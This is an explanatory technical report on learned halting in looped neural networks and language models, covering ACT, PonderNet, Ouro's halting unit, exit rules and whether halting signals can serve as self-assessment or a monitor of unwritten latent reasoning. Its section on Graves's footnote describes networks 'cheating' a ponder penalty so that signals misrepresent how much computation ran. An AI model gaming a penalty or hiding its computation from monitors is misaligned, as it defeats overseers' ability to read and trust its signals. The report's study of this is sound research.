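# Learned halting in neural networks as a form of self-assessment

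## What a halting signal is, and what self-assessment would require

Learned halting lets a neural network use different amounts of computation on different inputs. The network repeats one step of processing. After each repetition, a small trained part computes a number, the halting signal, from the network's internal state, and a rule turns that number into a decision to stop or continue. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) gave the technique its usual form. PonderNet, a probabilistic version, followed in 2021, and by 2025 language models with billions of parameters had halting signals.

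On one view, a high halting signal is roughly the network's judgement that its answer is ready, which makes halting a simple form of self-assessment. On another view, the signal only determines how much computation to spend, and any link to the quality of the answer is a by-product. The disagreement has some practical importance because the repeated steps leave no text behind. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, point out that monitoring a model's written chain of thought misses any reasoning the model never writes down. The network already computes the halting signal, so if the signal did track the quality of the answer, a monitor could use it with almost no extra computation.

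### Fixed depth, loops and exit rules

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a token's state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context, and returns a modified state. An output layer reads the last state and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The layers have different weights, and training fits each one to the output of the layer below it. A 24-layer model applies all 24 layers to every token, whether it is a comma or the last digit of a long sum. Graves objected that the experimenter has to fix the amount of computation in advance, even though the length of a problem is a poor guide to how much work it takes to solve. Designers can add exits partway up an ordinary stack, but the model still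 can't apply more layers than the stack contains.

A looped language model applies the same block of layers several times. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey, write the basic scheme in three lines, given here with *t* counting the loops:

- h₀ = P(x) turns the input into a first state;
- hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁) applies the shared block, once per loop;
- ŷ = G(hₜ) reads a prediction from the state after the final loop.

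The block F outputs a state of the same kind as its input, so it can be applied repeatedly, and its weights don't fix the number of times. For example, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes Nanbeige 4.2 3B, which runs one stack of 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model with the memory footprint of a 22-layer one.

More loops improve accuracy up to a point. Le and colleagues cite results for Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday inference. Accuracy was 58.5% after 8 loops, 64.7% after 16 and 65.2% after 32, so the last doubling added only half a percentage point. If most questions are finished early and a few need all 32 loops, a rule that distinguished between them would save a good deal of computation.

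Stopping early also requires early states that the readout can use, and that depends on training. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) adapted a looped model to choose among declared options. After a single loop, the model scored 58.4% when they had trained the readout after every loop and 35.6% when they had trained only the last one.

The part that produces the halting signal is the halting unit, which papers also call a gate or a halting head. It is usually tiny. In the PonderNet-style design that Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, describe, the unit multiplies the state by one learned weight vector and squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1:

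λₜ = σ(w · hₜ)

This is the probability of stopping at loop *t*, given that the token has got that far. The probability of stopping at exactly loop *t* is therefore

pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁),

and the last permitted loop takes whatever probability remains.

The network stops looping only when a separate exit rule is met. Most often, the rule adds up the stopping probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and stops at the first loop where the total reaches a threshold. The number of loops run by then is the stopping time. Wu and colleagues show how this can differ from what the probabilities suggest, using a token that may run up to eight loops. The halting unit puts 33% of the stopping probability on the first loop, 15% on the second and 18% on the eighth, and the probability-weighted average is 3.7 loops. With a threshold of 90%, the token still runs all eight loops because the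 total after seven is only 82%. With a threshold of 30%, it would stop after one.

An exit rule can also work without a halting unit. Huginn's rule compares the output probabilities of successive loops and stops when they barely change. This report calls such a measure an untrained readout. Other examples are the entropy of the output and the gap between its two leading options. Distinguishing the signal from the rule helps when interpreting results. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, compared a model's own halting unit with a probe trained afterwards and found that which one was preferred depended on how the thresholds were chosen.

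### Difficulty, confidence and two kinds of accuracy

"Difficulty" has three meanings in this literature. The first is the number of steps that a correct method requires. Graves tested this with vectors of 64 entries, of which a random number were 1 or −1 and the rest 0. The network had to determine whether the number of ones was odd, and vectors with more non-zero entries required more work. The second meaning is the error rate of the model under study on a given kind of input. The third is the number of other models that fail on an item, which is how Gan and colleagues grade their items.

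The number of steps a problem takes and the chance of getting it wrong often rise together. Gan and colleagues tested a commercial decision model, the Jev API, on chains of statements about who is lying ("Bert says that Omar tells the truth", and so on). It was right every time on one-step chains and 62.5% of the time on three-step chains, and from six steps on it did no better than chance. But the two don't always rise together. Adding two thirty-digit numbers takes many trivial steps, while naming the birthplace of a minor poet takes very few, yet most models will get it wrong. A stopping time might vary with the number of steps but not with the chance of error, or the reverse, so the claim that a network "thinks longer on hard inputs" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of difficulty is meant.

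Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer, or another score meant to express how likely the answer is to be right. A confidence score can be good or bad in two separate ways.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. Gan and colleagues compute it by sorting answers into ten equal-width confidence bins and finding the absolute gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

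Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

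Ten invented answers show how far apart the two can be.

| Answers | Confidence scores |
|---|---|
| Five right | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 |
| Five wrong | 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.91 |

All ten scores fall in the top bin, between 0.9 and 1. Their average is 0.946 but only half the answers are right, so the ECE is about 0.45, which is very poor. Yet the right answer scores higher in 24 of the 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.96. Someone who accepted only answers scoring at least 0.96 would get four answers, all of them right. If every score were replaced with 0.5, the ECE would drop to zero, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5 and the scores would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

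Discrimination is a fairer test of halting signals than calibration. The signal is a probability of stopping, and the usual designs do not train it to equal the probability of being right. Poor calibration in the raw number is therefore unsurprising, and a researcher with some answers marked right or wrong can rescale it afterwards. Rescaling that keeps the order of the scores does not change the AUROC, so it cannot fix a poor ranking.

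### Monitoring and control

Psychologists found the same distinction in people's judgements of their own memory, a form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The most useful framework here, from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), divides a cognitive system into an object level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Two relations connect the levels, defined by the direction in which information flows. In monitoring, information flows up and changes the meta level's model. In control, it flows down and starts, continues or ends an activity at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

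A stopping decision looks like control. Nelson and Narens count ending study of an item and ending a memory search as examples of control, and confidence in a retrieved answer as monitoring. They add that control alone provides no information about the object level, so a system also needs monitoring to steer sensibly.

Unlike a timer, a halting unit reads the network's state after every loop, so it receives information from the object level. That information could be about the computation, such as whether the answer has stopped changing. It could equally be about a feature of the input, such as its length, that correlated with needing more loops during training. The framework also requires a *model* of the object level, which is even harder for a single weight vector to provide, though the layers beneath it might already have done the modelling.

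When people stop is also a poor guide to what they know. Nelson and Narens recount an experiment in which people studied items at their own pace, with instructions to continue until they were sure they would recall every one. They then recalled 49%. The participants controlled how long they studied, but they based those decisions on inaccurate monitoring of their own learning. A memory search can end because the person has found an answer or because they have given up, and when they give up depends partly on what an answer is worth. People with a stronger feeling of knowing also search longer before giving up. A short search, on its own, could mean that the answer came easily or that the person gave up early. Stopping times in networks are ambiguous in the same way, and they can also be affected by a penalty on effort, as in Graves's training method, which penalizes the network for each extra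 step.

### Four claims

"Halting is self-assessment" can mean any of four things, in roughly increasing order of strength:

1. Stopping time varies with difficulty: harder inputs get more loops.
2. The halting signal predicts correctness: it ranks right answers above wrong ones.
3. The signal carries more than the output's own probabilities: it improves on what an observer could already learn from the model's confidence.
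4. The model can report the signal: asked about it, the model can put it into words.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. For example, a network might solve puzzles of many lengths using a halting unit that has learned to respond only to length. It would give longer puzzles the extra loops they need, and its error rate could be 5% at every length. Stopping time would then match the number of required steps perfectly, but an observer couldn't use it to tell which answers are wrong.

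A halting signal that identifies wrong answers may still be redundant. The halting unit and the output layer take the same state as input, and the unit may have learned only to respond to how strongly the output favours one option. The top output probability would then provide the same information. To establish that the signal adds information, a researcher has to show that it ranks right answers above wrong ones when their top probabilities are equal.

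Even if the halting signal passes that test, the model may have no way to report it. In the scheme above, the next loop receives the state hₜ, while the number λₜ goes only to the exit rule. A report would need another route from whatever the halting unit detected in the state to the words the model produces. A fluent reply to "how close were you to stopping?" is weak evidence of such a route, since a model can compose one from the way people write about effort and doubt. Nelson and Narens treat even human introspective reports as data to explain, with distortions to be measured, and a language model's reports deserve at least as much caution.

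The later claims can also hold when the first does not, because they concern the signal the exit rule uses rather than what the rule does. With a high threshold, nearly every token may run every loop, so that stopping time hardly varies, while the signal still separates good answers from bad.

Nearly all the evidence on these claims comes from small research models. Olszowiec and colleagues report that the released looped language models they survey have 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. Of the eight they examined, only five have a trained halting unit: four versions of Ouro, a family released in 2025, and LoopUS, a converted 1.7-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues trained their own models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's far more capable GPT-6 Astra is also looped, but rumours give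 researchers no halting signal to measure. Larger looped models with published designs include a 20-billion-parameter model with 2 billion parameters active per token, described in *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and a 40-billion-parameter programming model, described in *LoopCoder* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Both always run exactly two loops, so they have no stopping decision to study. According to *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), two loops is a common choice at that size because the gains from further loops fade quickly.

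## How Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet learn to stop

Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. For each batch of training examples, an algorithm computes the gradient and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. It is hard to train a decision to stop this way. A network can run three steps or four but not 3.01, so a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the step count. The gradient therefore doesn't indicate whether a shorter run would have been better.

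*Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2012) describes an early design that does not use gradients. A halt neuron ends the computation as soon as it becomes active. The other neurons are also switches, which output 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Each connection the computation uses adds to a running total of resource use, and the run ends when that total reaches a limit if the halt neuron has not already ended it. Schmidhuber proposed finding the weights by program search, which treats a set of weights as a program and favours short, fast programs. *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (2012) describes a working network of this type, with a single halt neuron and a fixed threshold. Graves kept the dedicated halting unit but replaced the on–off switch with a graded signal, so that gradient descent could train it.

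### Adaptive Computation Time

Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) was designed for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state from each item to the next. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per item, but a network with ACT can make several updates per item, all with the same weights. An extra input marks the first update for each item, so the network can tell a new item from another pass over the current one.

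As before, hₜ is the state after step *t* and λₜ is the halting signal. For each item, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. After each step, the halting unit computes λₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b), a number between 0 and 1, where *b* is a learned offset.
2. The network adds up the signals and stops at the first step, N, where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01, which makes the threshold 0.99.
3. Each step before the last receives a weight equal to its signal, so pₜ = λₜ. The last step receives the remainder, R, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier signals. The weights therefore always add up to 1.
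4. The output for the item is the weighted average of the outputs at all N steps. The state that the network carries to the next item is the same weighted average of the states.

The small allowance ε is there because a sigmoid never quite reaches 1. Without it, every item would need at least two steps, however high the first signal was.

The averaging makes the method trainable because a slight change in a signal slightly changes the average, which gives the prediction error a gradient with respect to the signals. Graves could have drawn a stopping step at random, but that would have added noise to the gradients. Averaging only makes sense if a blend of two states is also a meaningful state. Graves argued that this tends to be true of neural representations, and that the weight should in any case concentrate on a single step as training converges.

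An experiment has since cast doubt on the second argument. In *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017) trained image classifiers with ACT, then tested them with a simpler rule that stops at the first step whose halting signal exceeds 0.5 and uses only that step's output. Accuracy fell by at least 5%, which suggests that the weight was still spread over several steps.

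The last ingredient is a price on computation. Graves expected a network with no such price to keep going for as long as it could, so he added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + τ × (N + R)

The ponder cost of each item is N + R, and the method sums it over the sequence. The penalty weight τ sets how large a reduction in prediction error justifies one extra step. Graves also started the offset *b* at 1, so that the halting signals were high and the runs were short early in training. In most experiments he capped the number of steps at 100.

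### Why the penalty includes the remainder

Graves wanted to reduce N, the number of steps, but N is flat almost everywhere and jumps at isolated points. He therefore treated N as a constant when computing gradients and minimized the remainder R, which changes smoothly. Raising any halting signal before the last by a small amount lowers R by the same amount, so the penalty pushes all the earlier signals up equally. If they rise far enough, the total reaches the threshold one step sooner and N falls.

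Suppose the halting signals are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so the network stops at step N = 3 with a remainder R of 0.2, and the ponder cost, N + R, is 3.2. If training raises the second signal to 0.6, the cost falls to 3.1, and at 0.68 it is 3.02. At 0.69, the total reaches 0.99 after two steps, so N drops to 2, R rises to 0.7, and the cost jumps from about 3.01 to 2.7. The gradient does not account for this jump, even though training to reduce R moved the second signal towards it.

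Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020), in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, blame this approximation for noisy gradients and for ACT's trouble in finding a suitable number of steps. Figurnov and colleagues point out that the jumps also rule out some standard methods for training probabilistic models, because those methods need a continuous loss.

In the example, the third signal could have been any number from 0.19 upwards without changing the stopping time, the weights or the loss, so its gradient is exactly zero. The final signal is the only one that training on that input does not directly adjust, although its value still depends on the network's parameters, which other steps and other inputs have shaped. A final signal of 0.9 is therefore no evidence of a firmer decision to stop than a final signal of 0.2.

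### The cheat in the footnote

In a footnote, Graves discusses a seemingly cleaner alternative that treats each signal as the probability of stopping now, given that the network has not stopped already. The weights then follow the product formula that PonderNet later used, and the penalty can be the expected number of steps, which has a proper gradient. But Graves found that networks trained this way "cheat" by producing a first signal just below the halting threshold, then signals of zero for many steps, and finally one high enough to stop. The penalty is low because nearly all the probability is on the first step, even though the network runs for much longer.

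The networks made their late states and outputs very large, which let the late steps contribute heavily to the average despite their tiny weights. As an invented example, suppose the first signal is 0.98, the next eight are 0, and the tenth is 1. The first step then has a weight of 0.98 and the tenth a weight of 0.02, so the network is penalized for an expected 1.18 steps although it runs ten. If the vectors at step ten are a thousand times as large as those at step one, about 95% of the result comes from step ten.

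Figurnov and colleagues describe the same failure in deep networks. Graves's ponder cost prevents it because N counts the steps the network actually ran. The failure also matters for the self-assessment view because the halting signals kept the loss low without describing the computation. Someone reading them would have concluded that the work was 98% finished after one step, when the answer came almost entirely from the tenth.

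### PonderNet

Two later methods also interpreted the signals as probabilities and found other ways to make this safe. In Probabilistic ACT, Figurnov and colleagues treated the stopping step as a random variable whose distribution depends on the signals. They combined it with a prior, a distribution fixed in advance that favours short runs. During training, they replaced the all-or-nothing choice to stop with a random but smooth approximation. At test time, the network could stop at the first signal above 0.5. On image classification, the method matched ACT's trade-off between speed and accuracy.

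Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, used the same formula and the same family of priors with a different loss. Here pₜ is the probability of stopping at exactly step *t*: the signal λₜ times the chance that the network has got that far. The loss is

total loss = Σₜ pₜ × L(y, ŷₜ) + β × KL(p ‖ G).

In the first term, L(y, ŷₜ) is the error of the prediction the network would make if it stopped at step *t*. ACT averages the predictions and then scores the average, whereas PonderNet scores each prediction and then averages the scores. Scoring each prediction separately removes the incentive for Graves's cheat. If a step has 2% of the probability, its error gets 2% of the weight, and enlarging the step's output cannot change that weight.

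Scoring every step also makes each step usable as a stopping point. Wu and colleagues trained looped language models with both types of loss, ran all eight loops, and read the prediction from the last state alone. They measured quality in bits per byte, the average prediction error per byte of text. Models trained on an average of the states got worse by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte, while those trained on every step did not get worse. That increase is large, since the gap between their smallest and largest models was 0.24.

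The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the stopping probabilities are from the prior G. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. G is the geometric distribution that results from stopping with the same probability *g* at every step (λₚ in the paper). Its mean is 1/*g* steps, so *g* = 0.2 gives an expected five steps. Banino and colleagues wanted the term to pull the network towards the expected number of steps and to keep some probability on every step so that training continues to explore them.

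Expanding the KL term shows how close it is to Graves's penalty. Apart from a constant,

KL(p ‖ G) = −ln(1 − g) × (expected number of steps) − (entropy of p),

where the entropy is larger the more evenly the stopping probabilities are spread. The geometric prior therefore contains a fixed price per expected step, and the entropy rewards keeping several stopping points open. Figurnov and colleagues use the same conversion in the other direction, turning a price of τ per step into a geometric prior with *g* = 1 − exp(−τ). With the value β = 0.01 that Banino and colleagues used, a prior of ten steps charges about 0.001 per expected step. They warn that τ and β are not equivalent, and the entropy reward is one reason. Another is that the KL term has the same units as the usual prediction loss, while ACT adds an error to a number of steps.

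During training, PonderNet runs until the accumulated stopping probability exceeds 0.95. At test time, after each step t, it stops with probability λₜ and, if it stops, outputs that step's prediction. Unlike ACT, it can therefore stop at different steps on different runs with the same input.

Wu and colleagues compared this sampling with a fixed threshold on a 140-million-parameter model they had trained on every step. Sampling used 4.3 loops per token, against 3.1 for the threshold, at practically the same quality. On a model of the same size trained on averaged states, sampling did much worse, trailing a model without a halting unit by 0.23 bits per byte at the same number of loops.

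### The same signals in both methods

The two methods treat the same signals differently, as in an example with signals of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose PonderNet may run at most four steps, so the fourth takes whatever probability is left. Suppose also that the question has two possible answers and the last row lists the network's scores for the right one, where 0 means undecided and higher is better.

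| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting signal | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | not needed |
| ACT weight | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | not run |
| PonderNet stopping probability | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Score for the right answer | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

ACT runs three steps and takes a weighted average of the scores: 0.3 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.35. A sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.59 for the right answer. The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, or 0.53. With τ = 0.01, the ponder cost of 3.2 adds 0.032, for a total loss of about 0.57.

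PonderNet computes a separate loss for each step, here 1.31, 0.47, 0.13 and 0.05. Weighted by the stopping probabilities, these losses sum to 0.59, and two-thirds of that comes from the poor first prediction. The KL divergence from a prior with *g* = 0.5, cut off at four steps, is 0.17. Multiplied by β = 0.01, it adds 0.002 to the loss.

The second signal, 0.5, is half of the whole budget in ACT, but in PonderNet it is half of the 0.7 that remained after step 1, or 0.35. To reproduce ACT's weights, PonderNet would need signals of 0.3, 0.71 and 1. A constant signal of 0.3 would stop ACT at step 4 every time. With the same signal and no cap on steps, PonderNet would run for 3.3 steps on average and continue past step 4 in 24% of cases.

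An ACT signal therefore means little on its own. A signal of 0.2 ends the computation if the earlier signals add up to 0.8, but not if it is the first. PonderNet's λₜ can be interpreted by itself, as the probability of stopping at step t if the network has not already stopped. That makes it closer to a judgement that the answer is ready, but only in form, because nothing in the formula requires λₜ to depend on the quality of the answer.

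Even the stopping time depends on the convention. ACT stops at step 3, while PonderNet's expected stopping time is 2.26 steps. A sampled PonderNet run can end at any of the four steps, and the common rule of stopping once the cumulative halting probability reaches 90% would require all four.

### How far the penalty and the prior set the step count

Graves considered ACT's sensitivity to the time penalty τ a weakness. He had to set τ by hand and saw no principled way to choose it unless computing time and error could be measured in the same unit, such as money. On the synthetic tasks, he trained 20 networks at each of many values of τ from 0.0001 to 1. On a logic task, high penalties cut the runs to a single step, so ACT had no effect. On a parity task, low penalties produced accurate networks, but their step counts varied widely between training runs with the same τ.

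Banino and colleagues repeated the parity task with 20 values of the penalty τ, including zero, and ten runs for each. ACT solved the task at only a few of these values, and even then results varied greatly between runs. Graves had reported average errors below 5% for all penalties up to 0.03. Both used the same small architecture, but Banino and colleagues set the learning rate three times as high and capped computation at 20 steps instead of 100. ACT seems to be sensitive to other settings besides the penalty.

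In a language model, the useful range of τ can be narrow. Wu and colleagues used ACT to train looped models with 140 million parameters and a maximum of eight loops, at seven values of τ. The results below are for an exit threshold of 90%.

| τ | Average loops run | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.99 | 1.203 |
| 0.003 | about 7.95 to 7.98 | 1.203 |
| 0.01 | 7.18 | 1.205 |
| 0.03 | 6.79 | 1.208 |
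| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.253 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.255 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.253 |

When τ is below 0.01, nearly every token runs all eight loops, and when it is 0.1 or higher, every token stops after one. The stopping time differs appreciably from token to token only at the two values in between. At the other five settings, it contains almost no information about the input, regardless of what the halting unit might have been able to detect. Wu and colleagues conclude that τ "selects a depth, not a policy". The results for the four largest values come from one training run each, but the pattern is clear.

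Eyzaguirre and Soto added ACT to MAC, a network that answers questions about images in a series of reasoning steps, usually 12. On CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, ACT averaged only 3.2 steps with no penalty for extra steps, and changing the penalty did not change the average. This contradicts Graves's expectation that an unpenalized network would run as long as possible.

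The low step count may be partly a result of how training began. Eyzaguirre and Soto did not set a special offset for the halting unit, so its signals would have started near 0.5, and two such signals are enough to reach 0.99. With no gradient through N, the count may never have moved far from two. Figurnov and colleagues instead started the offset at −3, which gives signals of about 0.05. ACT would need 21 of these to stop, more than the 18 steps available in the largest blocks they used.

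PonderNet was meant to be more robust, and it was on the parity task. Banino and colleagues tried ten values of *g*, and the network failed only at 0.9, a prior of barely more than one step. With a prior of ten steps, the network still settled at an average of about three. By the conversion above, priors between *g* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.9 correspond to penalties of 0.001 to 0.023 per expected step. That range is not narrow compared with the τ values they tested for ACT, so the comparison looks fair in that respect.

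But they kept β, the weight of the prior, at 0.01 throughout, and this weight matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues used a prior with an average of 3.1 loops and varied β, scoring every loop as PonderNet does. At β = 0.01, the expected number of loops rose during training from about 3.0 to 5.5, well above the prior's average. At β = 1, almost every token stopped at the same loop, and the exit threshold determined which one: the fourth at 70%, the third at 50% and the second at 40%. At β = 0.1, the stopping time varied between tokens.

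The upward drift under a weak prior comes from the loss itself. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the drift reinforces itself. Later loops usually predict slightly better, so training shifts stopping probability towards them. Those loops then count for more in training, improve further and attract still more probability, until all of it is on the last loop. Zhu and colleagues used a prior that treats all loops equally because they wanted exits to depend on the input's difficulty rather than on a general preference for short runs.

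Other teams have also seen PonderNet-style training collapse:

- On binary addition, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that the result depended on the order of the training data, and that the network often ended up stopping at nearly the same step every time.
- In *CHASE* (2026), which continued training fixed-loop models with an exit gate, too small an entropy reward collapsed the stopping distribution and too large a one left it over-regularized. The final value was 0.25.
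- *AdaPonderLM* (2026) found that a simple learned gate in a 70-million-parameter model was highly unstable. Frequently almost no tokens stopped early, or all of them stopped at the first step.

These results make it hard to claim that PonderNet is insensitive to its settings. It was robust on a small task with a single value of β.

This limits what a stopping time can mean as an absolute quantity. The clearest case is DACT, Eyzaguirre and Soto's differentiable version of ACT, which does respond to its penalty. On GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, lowering the penalty from 0.05 to 0.001 raised the average number of steps from 1.63 to 3.69 and accuracy from 77.23% to 77.31%. The second network ran longer because its penalty was lower, so the extra steps are not evidence that the questions were harder for it or that its answers were less certain. A count of three steps can't be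 interpreted without knowing the penalty or prior, the exit rule and the typical count for that network.

Comparisons between inputs within one trained network are more reliable, because the same penalty on computation applies to all of them. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives some support for this, using untrained readouts on a task where difficulty is the number of operations required. A geometric prior with *g* = 0.3 made the model's output settle into a confident state at earlier loops than a uniform prior did, but problems with more operations still took longer to reach that state than problems with fewer.

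## How looped language models decide when to stop

The Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018, brought Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) from recurrent networks to transformers. It applies one shared block repeatedly, and halting signals can end the repetition early. Wu and colleagues describe ACT and PonderNet as the two standard designs, and recent looped language models with a halting unit use variants of them. A sparse version of the Universal Transformer from 2023 reportedly cut computation by 50%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this figure was estimated from the loops its exit rule skipped and that nobody had measured the running time.

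Some designers have avoided learned halting. LT2, a family of looped models from 2026, kept the number of loops fixed in pretraining. According to *CHASE*, LT2's designers did this because the halting rule is not differentiable, results are sensitive to the penalty on computation, and tokens that stop at different times slow the hardware down.

### Stopping without a halting unit

Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues presented in 2025, has an exit rule but no halting unit. It uses KL divergence to measure how much the output changes between successive loops. According to Pagadala, the model stops looping on a token once the divergence falls below 0.0005.

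This test is strict. If the model has narrowed the choice to two tokens and one more loop raises the favourite from 78% to 80%, the divergence is about 0.0012 and looping continues. A rise from 79% to 80% gives about 0.0003, and looping stops for that token. But the test doesn't measure how probable the favourite is, so a prediction stuck at 50% passes as easily as one stuck at 99%. A wrong answer that has stopped changing also passes. Anyone who can see the output after every loop could compute the divergence, so Huginn has no separate halting signal to study.

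Mixture-of-Recursions, by Bae and colleagues (2025), uses routing instead. A trained router sets how many times each token passes through the shared block, within a budget that is fixed at training, according to Wu and colleagues. Under a fixed budget, extra loops for one token leave fewer for others. A high loop count therefore shows that the router ranked a token above other tokens, which is only weak evidence about whether the answer was ready. A router that sets the depth before the loops run also has no result to assess, whereas a halting unit reads the state after each loop.

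### Ouro's halting unit and its first stage of training

Ouro is the most thoroughly studied language model with a trained halting unit. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with 1.4 billion parameters and a 48-layer model with 2.6 billion, both on 7.7 trillion tokens. They started with eight loops but cut the number to four after the training loss spiked. Each model also has a "Thinking" version, trained further on worked solutions in mathematics, programming and science.

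The halting unit is the usual single linear layer with a sigmoid, and its signals define stopping probabilities by PonderNet's formula. With a threshold *q* on the cumulative probability, a token stops at the first loop *t* where

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ) ≥ q,

and otherwise at the fourth. For example, signals of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 bring the total to 10%, 55% and 82%. With *q* = 0.5 the token stops after two loops, and with *q* = 0.9 it goes on to the fourth. The user can change *q* without retraining.

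Training has two stages. In the first, the unit and the language model learn together from the loss

total loss = Σₜ pₜ × ℓₜ − β × H(p),

where ℓₜ is the prediction loss after loop *t* and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities. For four loops, the KL divergence from a uniform prior is ln 4 − H(p), so rewarding entropy is the same as penalizing distance from a uniform prior. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.1 at first and later to 0.05, partly to weaken the pull towards uniform. They also compared priors on a 776-million-parameter model. Geometric priors led to a higher training loss than the uniform one, and the gap grew as the prior favoured earlier stops.

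For given losses, the stopping distribution that minimizes this total has a simple form:

pₜ is proportional to exp(−ℓₜ / β).

In an invented example, the losses after the four loops are 2.00, 1.90, 1.85 and 1.85. With β = 0.05, the best stopping probabilities are about 2%, 15%, 41% and 41%. Subtracting 1.8 from every loss leaves 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, but doesn't change the best stopping probabilities. After the fourth loop, the model gives the actual next token a probability of 16% in the first case and 95% in the second.

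The first stage therefore trains the unit to rank the loops of one token against each other, not to distinguish good predictions from bad ones. A real halting unit doesn't have access to the actual next token, so it can only approximate this target from the state. Its signal might still correlate with prediction quality if tokens that need more loops also tend to end with worse predictions.

### The second stage: training on realized improvement

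In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the halting unit. For each token they measure how much the latest loop reduced the prediction loss:

Iₜ = max(0, ℓₜ₋₁ − ℓₜ).

They turn this improvement into a target for the probability of continuing,

wₜ = σ(50 × (Iₜ − 0.005)),

and train 1 − λₜ to match it. The constant 0.005 works as a price. An improvement of exactly that size gives a target of 0.5, an improvement of 0.02 gives 0.68, and one of 0.1 gives 0.99.

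This comes close to training the unit on the value of continuing, meaning the expected reduction in error from further loops, weighed against the computation they use. But the target after loop three is based on whether loop three helped, which is only a guide to whether loop four will. As in the first stage, the target doesn't depend on how good the prediction is in absolute terms, so a token whose loss stays at 6 and a token whose loss stays at 0.01 both get the lowest possible target for continuing. Other teams have instead trained halting units on whether the answer is right.

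The published constants also cap the ideal stopping signal at 0.56, because the improvement can't be negative and the target for continuing therefore never falls below σ(−0.25), or 0.44. If a token gains nothing from its second and third loops and its first stopping signal is near zero, ideal signals afterwards bring the cumulative probability of stopping to 56% after two loops and 81% after three. A threshold of 90% would still send the token through the fourth loop.

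Zhu and colleagues tested both versions of the unit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. At an average of 2.5 loops, accuracy was about 64% with first-stage training alone and 66% with the second stage added. They concluded that even the first-stage unit substantially outperforms a fixed number of loops, but its advantage looks small at this average. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scores 60.4% with two loops and 66.7% with three, so randomly giving half the questions two loops and the rest three would score about 63.6%. Most of the fully trained unit's gain over this random split came from the second stage. A simple threshold on how much the state changed between loops scored within one or two points of the fully trained unit.

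### The released code runs every loop

Pagadala found that Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token rather than stopping early, then uses the halting signals to choose which loop's state to pass to the output layer. A "stopping time" of two means that the model computed all four loops and used the state from the second.

Attention, the part of a transformer through which a token draws on earlier ones, makes it hard to stop individual tokens early. At every loop, each layer stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens look up at the same loop. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* that if a token actually stopped after two loops, it would have no keys and values for the third, and any later token that ran a third loop would need them.

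They let later tokens use the stopped token's last available keys and values, as Huginn does. This change allowed Ouro to actually skip loops without retraining. On six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the 2.6-billion-parameter Thinking model averaged 48.9% with two loops for every token, 61.8% with three and 62.1% with four. With a threshold of 0.3, it averaged 58.5% while running 2.30 loops per token. Linear interpolation between the results for two and three loops would give only about 53% at 2.30 loops per token.

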